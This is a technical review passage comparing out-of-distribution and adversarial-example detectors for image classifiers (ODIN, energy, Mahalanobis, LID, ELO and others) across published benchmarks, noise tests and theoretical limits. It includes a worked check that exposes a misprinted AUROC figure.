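*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) accepts shift detection as a legitimate goal but argues that classifiers are the wrong tool for it. A detector based on a classifier's uncertainty measures how uncertain the network is about which known class to choose, but shift detection requires determining whether the input comes from a different distribution. A network trained only on cars and trucks does not need to learn the features that distinguish a dog from both. It may classify the dog as a car with high confidence, and it may have low confidence on a normal vehicle that looks like something between a car and a truck.

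## Why a detector that catches one kind of anomaly misses another

A detector that relies on a network's confidence misses any anomaly that the network classifies confidently, such as the dog mistaken for a car. Other detectors use the raw logits or the features, which are the values computed in the network's hidden layers. Each of these detectors reduces many internal values to one score, and it misses any anomaly whose score falls in the normal range. Which anomalies it misses depends on the formula for the score.

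### Scores computed from the logits

ODIN, from Liang and colleagues, makes two changes to maximum softmax. It first divides the logits $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 gives ordinary softmax. Liang and colleagues tried values up to 1,000, which has become the usual default. At that temperature the probabilities of all $K$ classes are almost equal, and the largest one is approximately

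$$\max_i S_i(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar z}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar z$ is the mean of the logits. The ranking of inputs then depends on how far the largest logit lies above the average logit, and the exponential no longer matters.

ODIN also changes every pixel of the image by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, in the direction that raises the largest probability:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log \max_i S_i(x;T)\right)$$

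ODIN's perturbation strengthens the network's answer, whereas an adversarial perturbation overturns it. Liang and colleagues found that ODIN's perturbation can raise the probability more for normal images than for images of unknown classes. With a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, maximum softmax missed 34.7% of cropped ImageNet photographs at a 5% false alarm rate, while ODIN missed 4.3%. With a Wide ResNet, ODIN reduced the miss rate less, from 38.9% to 23.4%.

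Two other detectors skip the softmax probabilities:

$$\text{maximum logit score} = -\max_i z_i, \qquad \text{energy} = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) found in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that the maximum logit outperformed earlier detectors on all their large-scale tasks. The energy score, introduced in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), should be low for data like the training data and high for other data (*Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, 2022).

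The maximum logit score, which is the negative of the largest logit, and the energy both use information that softmax discards. Adding 10 to every logit lowers both scores by 10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Both are still closely related to the largest softmax probability, whose logarithm equals the largest logit plus the energy.

Unknown classes tend to change all of these scores in the same direction. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that OOD inputs often produce flatter logits than normal inputs, with a lower maximum and higher logits for the other classes, although the mean is often similar. It proposes scoring inputs by the average gap between the largest logit and the others. Apart from a constant factor, this is the gap that determines ODIN's ranking at high temperatures.

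Attacks can raise or lower the logits. The table extends the earlier example of a classifier for cats, dogs and horses. It shows invented logits for a cat photograph that an attacker alters until the network classifies it as a dog.

| Input | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | 1 − largest probability | Minus average gap | Minus largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, unaltered | 4, 1, 0 | 0.064 | −3.50 | −4 | −4.07 |
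| Lorry | 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.371 | −1.25 | −2 | −2.46 |
| Cat, attack stopped at the class boundary | 3, 3, 0 | 0.512 | −1.50 | −3 | −3.72 |
| Cat, attack continued | 1, 8, 0 | 0.001 | −7.50 | −8 | −8.00 |

The lorry scores higher than the unaltered cat in every column. An attack that stops at the boundary leaves two classes nearly tied, which gives a very high softmax score but raises the energy only a little. If the attack continues past the boundary, every score falls below that of the unaltered cat, so any threshold low enough to flag the attack would also flag the cat.

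### Scores computed from internal features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Mahalanobis detector that most later comparisons use. It takes the feature vector $h(x)$ from one layer, and computes the mean $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes from the training images. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest class:

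$$\min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance scales each deviation according to the normal variation in the same direction. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score in the first feature and 16 in the second. The detector can therefore react to a small change in a feature that hardly varies among training images. It can also catch an attack that leaves the network confident, because one large logit is enough for high confidence, but the distance is small only if the whole feature vector resembles a known class.

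Lee and colleagues justify the formula by showing that if the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with a shared covariance, the class probabilities have the form of a softmax. The converse need not hold, so a softmax classifier's features may not be Gaussian.

The Mahalanobis detector has two extensions. One computes the distance at several layers and adds the results with learned weights, and the other perturbs the image to reduce its distance before scoring it. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with the house numbers of SVHN as anomalies, the basic version detected 54.5% of anomalies at a 5% false alarm rate. The detection rate rose to 91.5% with several layers, 92.3% with the perturbation and 96.4% with both. ODIN reached 86.6%, so whether the Mahalanobis detector beats ODIN here depends on the version.

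Kernel density with Bayesian uncertainty, from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), combines two scores designed for attacks. The density score compares the features in the last hidden layer with those of the $n$ training images of the predicted class:

$$\text{density}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x)-h(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The width $\sigma$ determines how close a training image must be to count. The uncertainty score runs the network $N$ times with dropout, which switches off random parts of it, and measures how much the vectors of class probabilities $p_k$ vary:

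$$\text{uncertainty}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lVert p_k \rVert^2 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k \right\rVert^2$$

A trained classifier then combines low density and high uncertainty into one anomaly score. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), density detects inputs far from a class's training data, and uncertainty detects inputs near low-confidence regions, where density is ineffective. Neither would catch an attack that moves an image's features into the middle of another class, where density is high and repeated runs of the network agree.

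Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) proposed for detecting attacks, measures how an input's nearest neighbours are spaced. Let $r_i$ be the distance from its features to those of its $i$-th nearest normal neighbour:

$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is higher when a point's nearest neighbours are all at similar distances from it. Four neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give a LID of 1.7, while distances of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give 5.8. LID is used to detect attacks on the idea that an attacked image lies slightly away from the surface formed by the normal data, so its neighbours are at similar distances and its LID is high. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*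 (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found that LID was ineffective when the attacker had computed the perturbation on a different network.

Early-layer output (ELO) needs neither class labels nor the network's answer. Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, take one early layer and average the absolute values in each of its channels over the whole image. They then draw a single boundary around the resulting vectors $q(x_i)$ for all $n$ training images. One formulation of this boundary is a sphere with centre $a$ and radius $R$:

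$$\min_{R,a,\xi} \; R^2 + \frac{1}{n\nu}\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert q(x_i)-a\rVert^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i, \;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the amount by which a training image lies outside the sphere, and a smaller $\nu$ penalises such exceptions more heavily. An input's anomaly score is its squared distance from the centre minus $R^2$. In practice, a kernel function replaces the plain distances, so the boundary can have a more complicated shape in the original features.

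Abdelzad and colleagues choose the layer that makes the fewest errors on a sample set of OOD images. For CIFAR-10, they chose the second convolutional layer of VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, and the thirteenth residual layer of a 44-layer ResNet, so what counts as an early layer varies between networks. They suggest that late layers specialise in telling the known classes apart, while earlier ones keep general properties of the images.

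### What unknown classes and attacks do to the scores

Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested most of these formulas on both unknown classes and attacks in their BROAD benchmark. The table gives AUROCs in percent, with the vision transformer first and ResNet-50 second.

| Detector | Unknown classes | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 90.6 / 67.3 | 58.5 / 61.2 |
| ODIN | 91.7 / 73.6 | 52.3 / 54.4 |
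| Maximum logit | 95.3 / 73.7 | 59.7 / 59.6 |
| Energy | 95.5 / 73.8 | 59.7 / 59.6 |
| Mahalanobis, first block of layers | 53.4 / 63.5 | 67.7 / 55.0 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4 / 72.3 | 74.8 / 68.9 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers averaged | 89.2 / 72.7 | 85.6 / 71.5 |

Maximum logit and energy clearly improve on maximum softmax for unknown classes, but not consistently for attacks. ODIN also beats maximum softmax on unknown classes, but does worse on attacks with both networks. A likely reason is that ODIN's perturbation strengthens whatever answer the network gives, including a wrong answer caused by an attack. The attack results include failed attacks, which probably makes detection look worse, since an image that keeps its class may also keep much of its normal confidence.

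The length (norm) of the feature vector may explain part of the difference between the two families. Each logit is a weighted sum of the last layer's features plus a constant. Doubling all of an image's features doubles the gaps between its logits, apart from the constants, and makes the network more confident. An unknown class that activates the learned features only weakly would therefore produce short feature vectors and low confidence. An attacker can raise the logit of a wrong class by increasing the features that support it, which can lengthen the vector.

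Guille-Escuret and colleagues say that unknown classes generally have lower norms, and mention CSI, a detector that uses this pattern by multiplying its score by the norm. For attacks, they say only that norms may be abnormally high. They measured a related quantity instead, the norm of the logit vector, which did little better than chance on unknown classes (52% and 53%). For unknown classes, how the logits are spread out appears to matter more than their overall size.

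### Zhao and colleagues' comparison

Zhao and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons of these formulas on both OOD inputs and several attacks. Their 2021 experiments used five networks, all small by today's standards:

| Network | Normal data | Accuracy | OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST digits | 99.2% | Fashion-MNIST clothing; Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters |
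| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | TinyImageNet, LSUN, iSUN, SVHN |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | TinyImageNet, LSUN, iSUN, SVHN |
| VGG-16 | SVHN house numbers | 95.6% | TinyImageNet, LSUN, iSUN, CIFAR-10 |
| ResNet | SVHN house numbers | 96.1% | TinyImageNet, LSUN, iSUN, CIFAR-10 |

TinyImageNet consists of ImageNet photographs, and LSUN and iSUN show scenes. Zhao and colleagues attacked each network in five ways:

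- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, changes all pixels in a single step that increases the network's error.
- BIM-a, the basic iterative method, takes many small steps and stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image.
- BIM-b takes a fixed number of such steps and continues well past that point.
- JSMA changes a small number of pixels that strongly affect the network's answer.
- CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for a very small change that still causes a misclassification.

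The next table gives the AUROCs in percent for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. A dash means that Zhao and colleagues did not report that combination.

| Anomalies | Maximum softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis | ELO | Density and uncertainty | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 89.79 | 92.79 | 90.68 | 96.45 | – | – |
| LSUN | 90.90 | 94.58 | 93.05 | 98.13 | – | – |
| iSUN | 90.89 | 94.53 | 92.61 | 97.77 | – | – |
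| SVHN | 89.01 | 91.92 | 85.56 | 97.15 | – | – |
| FGSM | – | – | 95.75 | 98.59 | 87.66 | 98.11 |
| BIM-a | – | – | 97.27 | 51.08 | 76.36 | 64.40 |
| BIM-b | – | – | 75.95 | 57.55 | 52.25 | 48.98 |
| JSMA | – | – | 98.73 | 48.49 | 94.65 | 67.70 |
| CW | – | – | 96.96 | 65.27 | 80.04 | 66.11 |

ELO was better than Mahalanobis at detecting OOD images from TinyImageNet, with an AUROC of 96.45% against 90.68%, but worse at detecting CW attacks, with 65.27% against 96.96%. The gaps were larger at a 5% false alarm rate. ELO caught 84.7% of the TinyImageNet images and Mahalanobis caught 46.6%, while for CW images the rates were 7.4% for ELO and 86.2% for Mahalanobis.

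The other four networks show a similar contrast, with some exceptions. Each cell gives the AUROC for Mahalanobis first and ELO second, and the top row gives averages across the OOD test sets.

| Anomalies | LeNet, MNIST | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, SVHN | ResNet, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD, average | 98.6 / 99.9 | 82.8 / 98.3 | 94.0 / 97.4 | 94.2 / 98.0 |
| FGSM | 96.7 / 100.0 | 82.1 / 100.0 | 96.9 / 99.2 | 95.3 / 99.9 |
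| BIM-a | 95.8 / 87.8 | 71.4 / 72.7 | 89.8 / 55.4 | 89.4 / 43.5 |
| BIM-b | 77.3 / 99.6 | 100.0 / 98.7 | 91.9 / 87.7 | 100.0 / 94.6 |
| JSMA | 97.8 / 57.4 | 92.2 / 93.4 | 98.5 / 55.6 | 97.0 / 53.5 |
| CW | 95.1 / 50.8 | 83.0 / 63.2 | 98.5 / 49.4 | 96.7 / 48.4 |

ELO had a higher AUROC than Mahalanobis on all 18 pairs of network and OOD set, but Mahalanobis had the higher AUROC on 17 of the 25 pairs of network and attack. The better detector also depended on the attack. On every network, ELO did better on FGSM and Mahalanobis did better on CW. Testing on FGSM alone would therefore make ELO look excellent at detecting attacks in general.

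A detector can catch an attack on one network and miss the same attack on another. On CIFAR-10, density and uncertainty detected BIM-b almost perfectly with the ResNet (an AUROC of 99.9%) but barely better than chance with VGG-16 (52.3%). Mahalanobis also did better with the ResNet, but by a smaller margin. The long attack may have moved the ResNet's features far beyond the normal range of any class, but moved those of VGG-16 into the normal range of the wrong class. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

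An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows even more clearly that two attacks can have opposite effects. They combined kernel density with the largest softmax probability in a detector for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. The detector's AUROC on BIM images was 96.8% when it was trained on BIM images but 3.1% when it was trained on FGSM images, so the FGSM-trained detector almost always ranked BIM images as more normal than unaltered ones. The combination of density and confidence that indicated an FGSM image was nearly the reverse of the one that indicated a BIM image.

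### Limits of the comparison

Zhao and colleagues conclude that methods for detecting OOD inputs generally do badly on attacks, and vice versa. Their tables give limited support for this, because only Mahalanobis, ELO and their own method, which combines an early layer with the logits, appear in both the OOD and the attack results. ELO is the only specialised OOD detector they tested on attacks. They did not test LID or density and uncertainty on OOD inputs, so the tables provide no direct evidence that attack detectors do badly on OOD inputs.

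BROAD independently supports the first half of the claim, since ODIN, maximum logit and energy all did much worse on attacks than on unknown classes. For the second half, Lee and colleagues tested LID on OOD inputs and report that Mahalanobis beat it in every case, so LID was the weaker method but did not necessarily fail.

"Mahalanobis" may also refer to different detectors in the two sets of results. For OOD inputs, Zhao and colleagues say they used only the logit layer, to avoid tuning the layer weights on particular OOD sets. They don't say which version they used for attacks. However, they say that LID and the combined density and uncertainty detector needed training on adversarial images, and don't mention Mahalanobis, which suggests that they used the single-layer version again. Their results also suggest this. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they report an AUROC of 82.1% for detecting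 FGSM, while Lee and colleagues' full version reached 99.9%, though the two groups may have used attacks of different strengths. If Zhao and colleagues' attack results come from several layers, they cannot show that the logit layer is better for detecting attacks.

Zhao and colleagues ran ODIN without its input perturbation in their main OOD comparison. With the perturbation, its AUROC for VGG-16 on TinyImageNet rose from 92.8% to 95.7%, close to ELO's 96.5%. ELO's lead on OOD inputs therefore depends partly on which version of ODIN it is compared with.

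### Is the layer responsible?

Zhao and colleagues conjecture that the contrast arises because the two kinds of anomaly become detectable at different depths in the network. An attack changes an image only slightly, so they expect its early features to remain close to normal. The change then grows from layer to layer until it is large enough to alter the network's answer. An image from a different source differs from the start, so an early layer is enough to detect it.

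A successful adversarial attack, by definition, changes which logit is largest. But the new logits may still look normal for the wrong class, so a detector that uses them may miss the attack.

The most direct support comes from a preliminary experiment in which Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of boundary at an early layer and at the logits of the CIFAR-10 ResNet. The early layer alone gave acceptable results on OOD inputs and random noise, and the logit layer alone did so on a few of the attacks.

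ELO's weakness on attacks may have other causes besides depth. It draws one boundary around all classes, so an attacked image that falls between two classes can still count as normal. It also uses a very small $\nu$ of 0.001, which makes the boundary loose. Mahalanobis measures the distance to the nearest class and adjusts for the normal variation of each feature. The two detectors therefore differ in several ways besides the layer they use.

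Other results contradict the simple version of the account. Lee and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distances at different depths of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. Early features often detected LSUN and TinyImageNet images better than the final features did, as the account predicts. But they also often did better on DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change that moves an input across the class boundary, so traces of a small perturbation can be detectable early on. Lee and colleagues averaged each channel over the image, as ELO does, so the averaging alone does not hide these traces. The adjustment for normal variation may reveal them.

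In BROAD, the last layer worked better than the first block for detecting both unknown classes and attacks, on both networks. On the vision transformer, the first block was close to chance on unknown classes (53%) and better on attacks (68%), which is the opposite of what the depth explanation predicts.

Early layers may detect a change in how the images were made rather than new classes, which would reconcile these results. BROAD's normal images and unknown classes are all photographs, with no comparable difference in format. In the small-image experiments, however, Abdelzad and colleagues shrank the TinyImageNet photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, which can alter fine texture. Zhao and colleagues' results for the house-number networks fit this explanation. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet both show everyday objects, but with VGG-16, ELO caught 92.1% of TinyImageNet and only 71.9% of CIFAR-10, where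 maximum softmax caught 78.1%. With the ResNet, ELO caught 93.7% of TinyImageNet and 80.1% of CIFAR-10. None of these studies isolated the effect of resizing, so this explanation is also a conjecture.

The size of the perturbation also matters. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) tested OOD detectors on PGD attacks that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. The detectors flagged few of the attacked images. The paper argues that such images should count as in-distribution, which would make most of these misses correct. That definition is defensible for detecting distribution shift but not for detecting errors. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) argues instead that OOD detectors should recognise even subtle changes, and describes PGD attacks as difficult for them.

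### Why no detector has a general guarantee

The failures described so far come from particular formulas, but a better formula cannot remove them entirely. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which anomalies matter.

Any detector fails if future anomalies look like the half of the normal images that it scores lowest. If its scores have no ties, a random anomaly then scores higher than a random normal image only 25% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.25. A different detector might do well on these anomalies, but it fails on the set built the same way from its own scores.

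The result shows only that some assumption about the anomalies is necessary. Excluding selections of ordinary photographs is reasonable, but it is already one such assumption. A less artificial assumption is that normal and anomalous inputs never overlap. A perfect detector then exists in principle, because it only has to flag everything outside the normal region. In practice, the designer has a limited number of training images and has to guess where that region ends.

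*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) studies this problem using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory. Roughly, a task is learnable if some method, given enough training data, comes as close as desired to the best possible error with high probability. The method must do this for every combination of normal and anomalous data in a specified collection, without seeing any anomalies during training. The paper derives a necessary condition for learnability and proves that out-of-distribution detection is not learnable for several such collections.

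Detection is difficult partly because normal and anomalous images can overlap. When an image could be either, the best decision depends on how common anomalies of that kind are. Normal training data contain no information about this, however many images there are.

Fang and colleagues point out that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data required depend on the particular distributions, instead of requiring one amount that suffices for all of them. Several of the negative results then become positive.

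Positive guarantees also depend on assumptions. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove guarantees for GEM, a detector that models the features of normal inputs as a mixture of Gaussians, and analyse how its performance depends on properties of the data. Such a model can justify flagging an unknown class whose features lie far from those of every known class, but it does not protect against an attack that moves an image's features close to the centre of the wrong class.

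## Random noise as a test

Images of random pixel values were among the first anomalies used to test detectors. Hendrycks and Gimpel included them in 2016, and Liang and colleagues in 2017. Noise is easy to generate, and its label is clear because random pixels will practically never form a handwritten digit. A photograph from an "unknown" class, by contrast, may show a known object in the background.

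Noise should also be easy to detect, because it differs from a photograph in almost every statistic. In uniform noise, neighbouring pixel values differ by a third of the full range on average, while in most photographs they are nearly equal. A rule that measured only this difference would catch uniform noise almost perfectly but would be useless for telling unknown classes from known ones. It would also score a completely black image as the most normal image possible. Passing a noise test therefore shows little about how well a detector handles other inputs, even other meaningless images.

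Failing a noise test is more informative than passing one, because noise is clearly anomalous and a person would notice it. When a detector fails to flag a photograph, it may be unclear whether the image was really anomalous, or whether a person would have done better. Some of the noise images used in these tests also occur in practice, for example when a camera fails or something covers the lens.

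### Why a network can be confident far from its data

Since noise resembles nothing in the training data, one might expect a network to be unsure about it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large class of networks the opposite happens at great distances. A ReLU is a function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Within one region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

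$$z_i(x) = v_i \cdot x + a_i$$

Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line passes through each of them at most once. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

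Let $k$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Its lead over every other class then grows in proportion to $\alpha$, while the constants stay the same. Its softmax probability is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_j)\cdot x \,-\, (a_k - a_j)}}$$

As $\alpha$ grows, every exponential in the sum shrinks towards zero, so $p_k$ approaches 1. Suppose there are two classes, with $(v_k - v_j)\cdot x = 0.3$ and $a_k - a_j = -1$, and the line is already in its last region at $\alpha = 1$. The probability of class $k$ is then 0.33 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.88 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.9997 at $\alpha = 30$.

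The argument fails only if two classes tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$. If no two classes have the same $v$ in any region, ties occur only in a negligible set of directions. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network.

ODIN's temperature does not solve the problem, because it divides the gaps between logits by the same number for normal and distant inputs. Its input perturbation makes the problem worse by moving the input towards higher confidence. A Mahalanobis detector is more likely to detect distant inputs. The features in the last hidden layer are also linear within each region, and the gaps between logits can only grow if the features grow too. The distance to every class mean therefore increases with $\alpha^2$, so a sufficiently distant input gets a very high anomaly score.

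Not all classifiers are highly confident far from the data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions centred on the training inputs. For an input far from all of these centres, every logit is close to zero, so the classes get almost equal probabilities.

However, the proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not apply directly to images. The theorem shows that nothing in the design of a ReLU network guarantees low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but it does not predict the confidence for a particular noise image, which has to be measured.

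Their own experiments also show that passing a noise test can mean little. They trained networks to give equal probabilities to all classes on noise images, then searched for nearby images that raised the confidence, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range. The networks were still highly confident on some of the altered images, even though these looked nothing like the training data. Including this search in training reduced the problem.

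### Noise and fooling images on five networks

Zhao and colleagues tested four detectors on noise, using the five networks described earlier. They drew Gaussian noise with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, then clipped it to the range from 0 to 1, which set about 62% of the values to exactly 0 or 1. The table gives detection rates in percent at 5% false alarms, with Gaussian noise first and fooling images second.

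| Network and normal data | Maximum softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Zhao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 2.07 | 100 / 100 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.75 / 0 | 58.42 / 0 | 97.43 / 0 | 100 / 97.23 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30.22 / 0 | 58.51 / 0 | 33.67 / 16.83 | 100 / 100 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 84.76 / 0 | 91.95 / 0 | 80.21 / 0 | 99.53 / 100 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 83.52 / 0 | 93.28 / 0 | 66.61 / 1.30 | 100 / 96.93 |

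Some detectors miss most Gaussian noise. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, maximum softmax caught 7.75% of it and Mahalanobis caught 97.43%. On a ResNet also trained on CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis caught only a third and did worse than ODIN. The digit network, whose normal images are the simplest, was the only one on which all four detectors succeeded.

The fooling images are closer to an attack on maximum softmax than to a test of how it handles noise, because the algorithm that generates them raises the same probability that maximum softmax uses. If more than one in twenty normal images scores above 0.001, the highest score a fooling image can get, the detection rate must be zero.

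The high rates for Zhao and colleagues' method need some caution for the same reason. The algorithm optimised the images against the network's confidence, not against the combination of an early layer and the logits that their method uses. They also didn't run the noise test on ELO, the early-layer detector they built on, so the results don't show how much of the improvement over Mahalanobis comes from their additions and how much from using an early layer.

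Fine-tuning can also greatly change the results for random noise. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to give low-confidence predictions on a set of unrelated images, maximum softmax detected 97.47% of the Gaussian noise on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, but still only 2.92% of the fooling images.

### A misprint that arithmetic can catch

For uniform noise on the ResNet trained on SVHN, Zhao and colleagues report a detection rate of 82.68% and an AUROC of 42.09% for maximum softmax, which cannot both be right.

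Let $d$ be the detection rate at 5% false alarms, and draw one anomaly and one normal input at random. The anomaly lies above the threshold with probability $d$, and the normal input lies at or below it with probability 0.95. When both happen, the detector has ordered the pair correctly. When the anomaly lies at or below the threshold and the normal input above it, the order is certainly wrong. Therefore

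$$0.95\,d \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - 0.05\,(1-d)$$

A detection rate of 82.68% requires an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 82.68%, or 78.5%. ODIN's entry in the same row is also impossible. It lists a detection rate of 93.08% with an AUROC of 46.74%, but that detection rate requires an AUROC of at least 88.4%.

The two AUROCs match those for fooling images in the row below, so someone probably copied them into the wrong row. The correct value for maximum softmax is probably near 97%, its AUROC for Gaussian noise on the same network. A reader who trusted the printed figure would conclude that maximum softmax ranks uniform noise as more normal than house numbers.

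The bounds can also show that two seemingly inconsistent figures are compatible. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, maximum softmax has a detection rate of only 7.75% for Gaussian noise but an AUROC of 90.26%. That detection rate allows any AUROC from 7.4% to 95.4%.

### When the same noise gives opposite results

Some disagreements between papers have no such simple explanation. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings and tested them on Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation that Zhao and colleagues used. The table gives AUROCs in percent for this noise and, for comparison, for shrunken photographs from TinyImageNet.

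| Network | ODIN, photographs | ODIN, noise | Maximum softmax, photographs | Maximum softmax, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 87.39 | 95.45 | 86.68 | 99.00 |
| VGG-16 | 86.46 | 5.51 | 84.85 | 32.97 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 89.07 | 99.77 | 87.64 | 97.71 |
| Wide ResNet, 40 layers | 87.79 | 83.53 | 86.48 | 83.81 |

A user could not tell from ODIN's results on photographs that its performance on noise depends heavily on the network. Its AUROC varies by less than three points between networks on the photographs, but on noise it ranges from almost perfect to near zero, where ODIN almost always rates noise as more normal than the normal images. To catch 95% of the noise on VGG-16, ODIN would have to flag 99.76% of normal images, compared with 0.54% on the 28-layer Wide ResNet.

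Zhao and colleagues reported an AUROC of 95.21% for ODIN on their own VGG-16, also trained on CIFAR-10. The two groups trained their networks separately. Henriksson and colleagues tuned ODIN once for all four networks and don't mention clipping the noise. Without clipping, most values would lie outside the range of real pixels. Any of these differences might explain the gap. Neither paper supports the general claim that ODIN detects Gaussian noise on VGG-16.

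### Seventeen unit tests

Software developers use unit tests to check that each small part of a program does what it should. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, applied the idea to detectors for ImageNet classifiers. They made 17 sets of 400 synthetic images, with the sizes and file formats of real ImageNet images:

- Four sets have no spatial structure: uniform noise, Gaussian noise, noise with every colour value either 0 or 1 (Rademacher noise), and ImageNet photographs with their pixels shuffled.
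- Four sets have a single colour per image: black, white, a random shade of grey, or any random colour.
- Four sets show coloured stripes, which vary in number, direction and choice of colours.
- Five sets contain blurred noise, which forms soft patches or blobs.

A detector fails a test if it misses more than 10% of the images at a 5% false alarm rate. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest this limit but let users choose their own. They ran the tests alongside NINCO, their collection of 5,879 photographs in 64 unknown classes.

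Most of the detectors in the comparison were described earlier. The comparison also includes ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how far the features depart from the main directions of variation in the training data. The cosine detector compares the direction of the feature vector with that of each class mean and ignores its length. The table gives the percentage of anomalies each detector missed on two networks, both pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection. The NINCO column is an average over the 64 classes.

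| Network | Detector | NINCO | Black | White | Grey | Horizontal stripes | Rademacher noise | Random colour | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Maximum softmax | 51.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | ViM | 32.6 | 0 | 100 | 46.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Vision transformer | Mahalanobis | 27.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | Cosine | 46.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
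| ConvNeXt | Maximum softmax | 47.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt | ViM | 41.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 41.2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| ConvNeXt | Mahalanobis | 49.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 42.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| ConvNeXt | Cosine | 44.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, ViM missed fewer photographs than maximum softmax did, but it missed every black, white and grey image. A test with random colours would not have revealed this failure, because ViM caught 99.5% of those images.

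ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis did worst on the unit tests, each failing more than one test on at least 21 of the 26 networks. Yet relative Mahalanobis, a variant that subtracts the distance to the overall mean of the training data, was the best detector, or close to it, on the photographs for most networks. The cosine detector failed more than one test on only seven networks and beat maximum softmax on NINCO fairly consistently.

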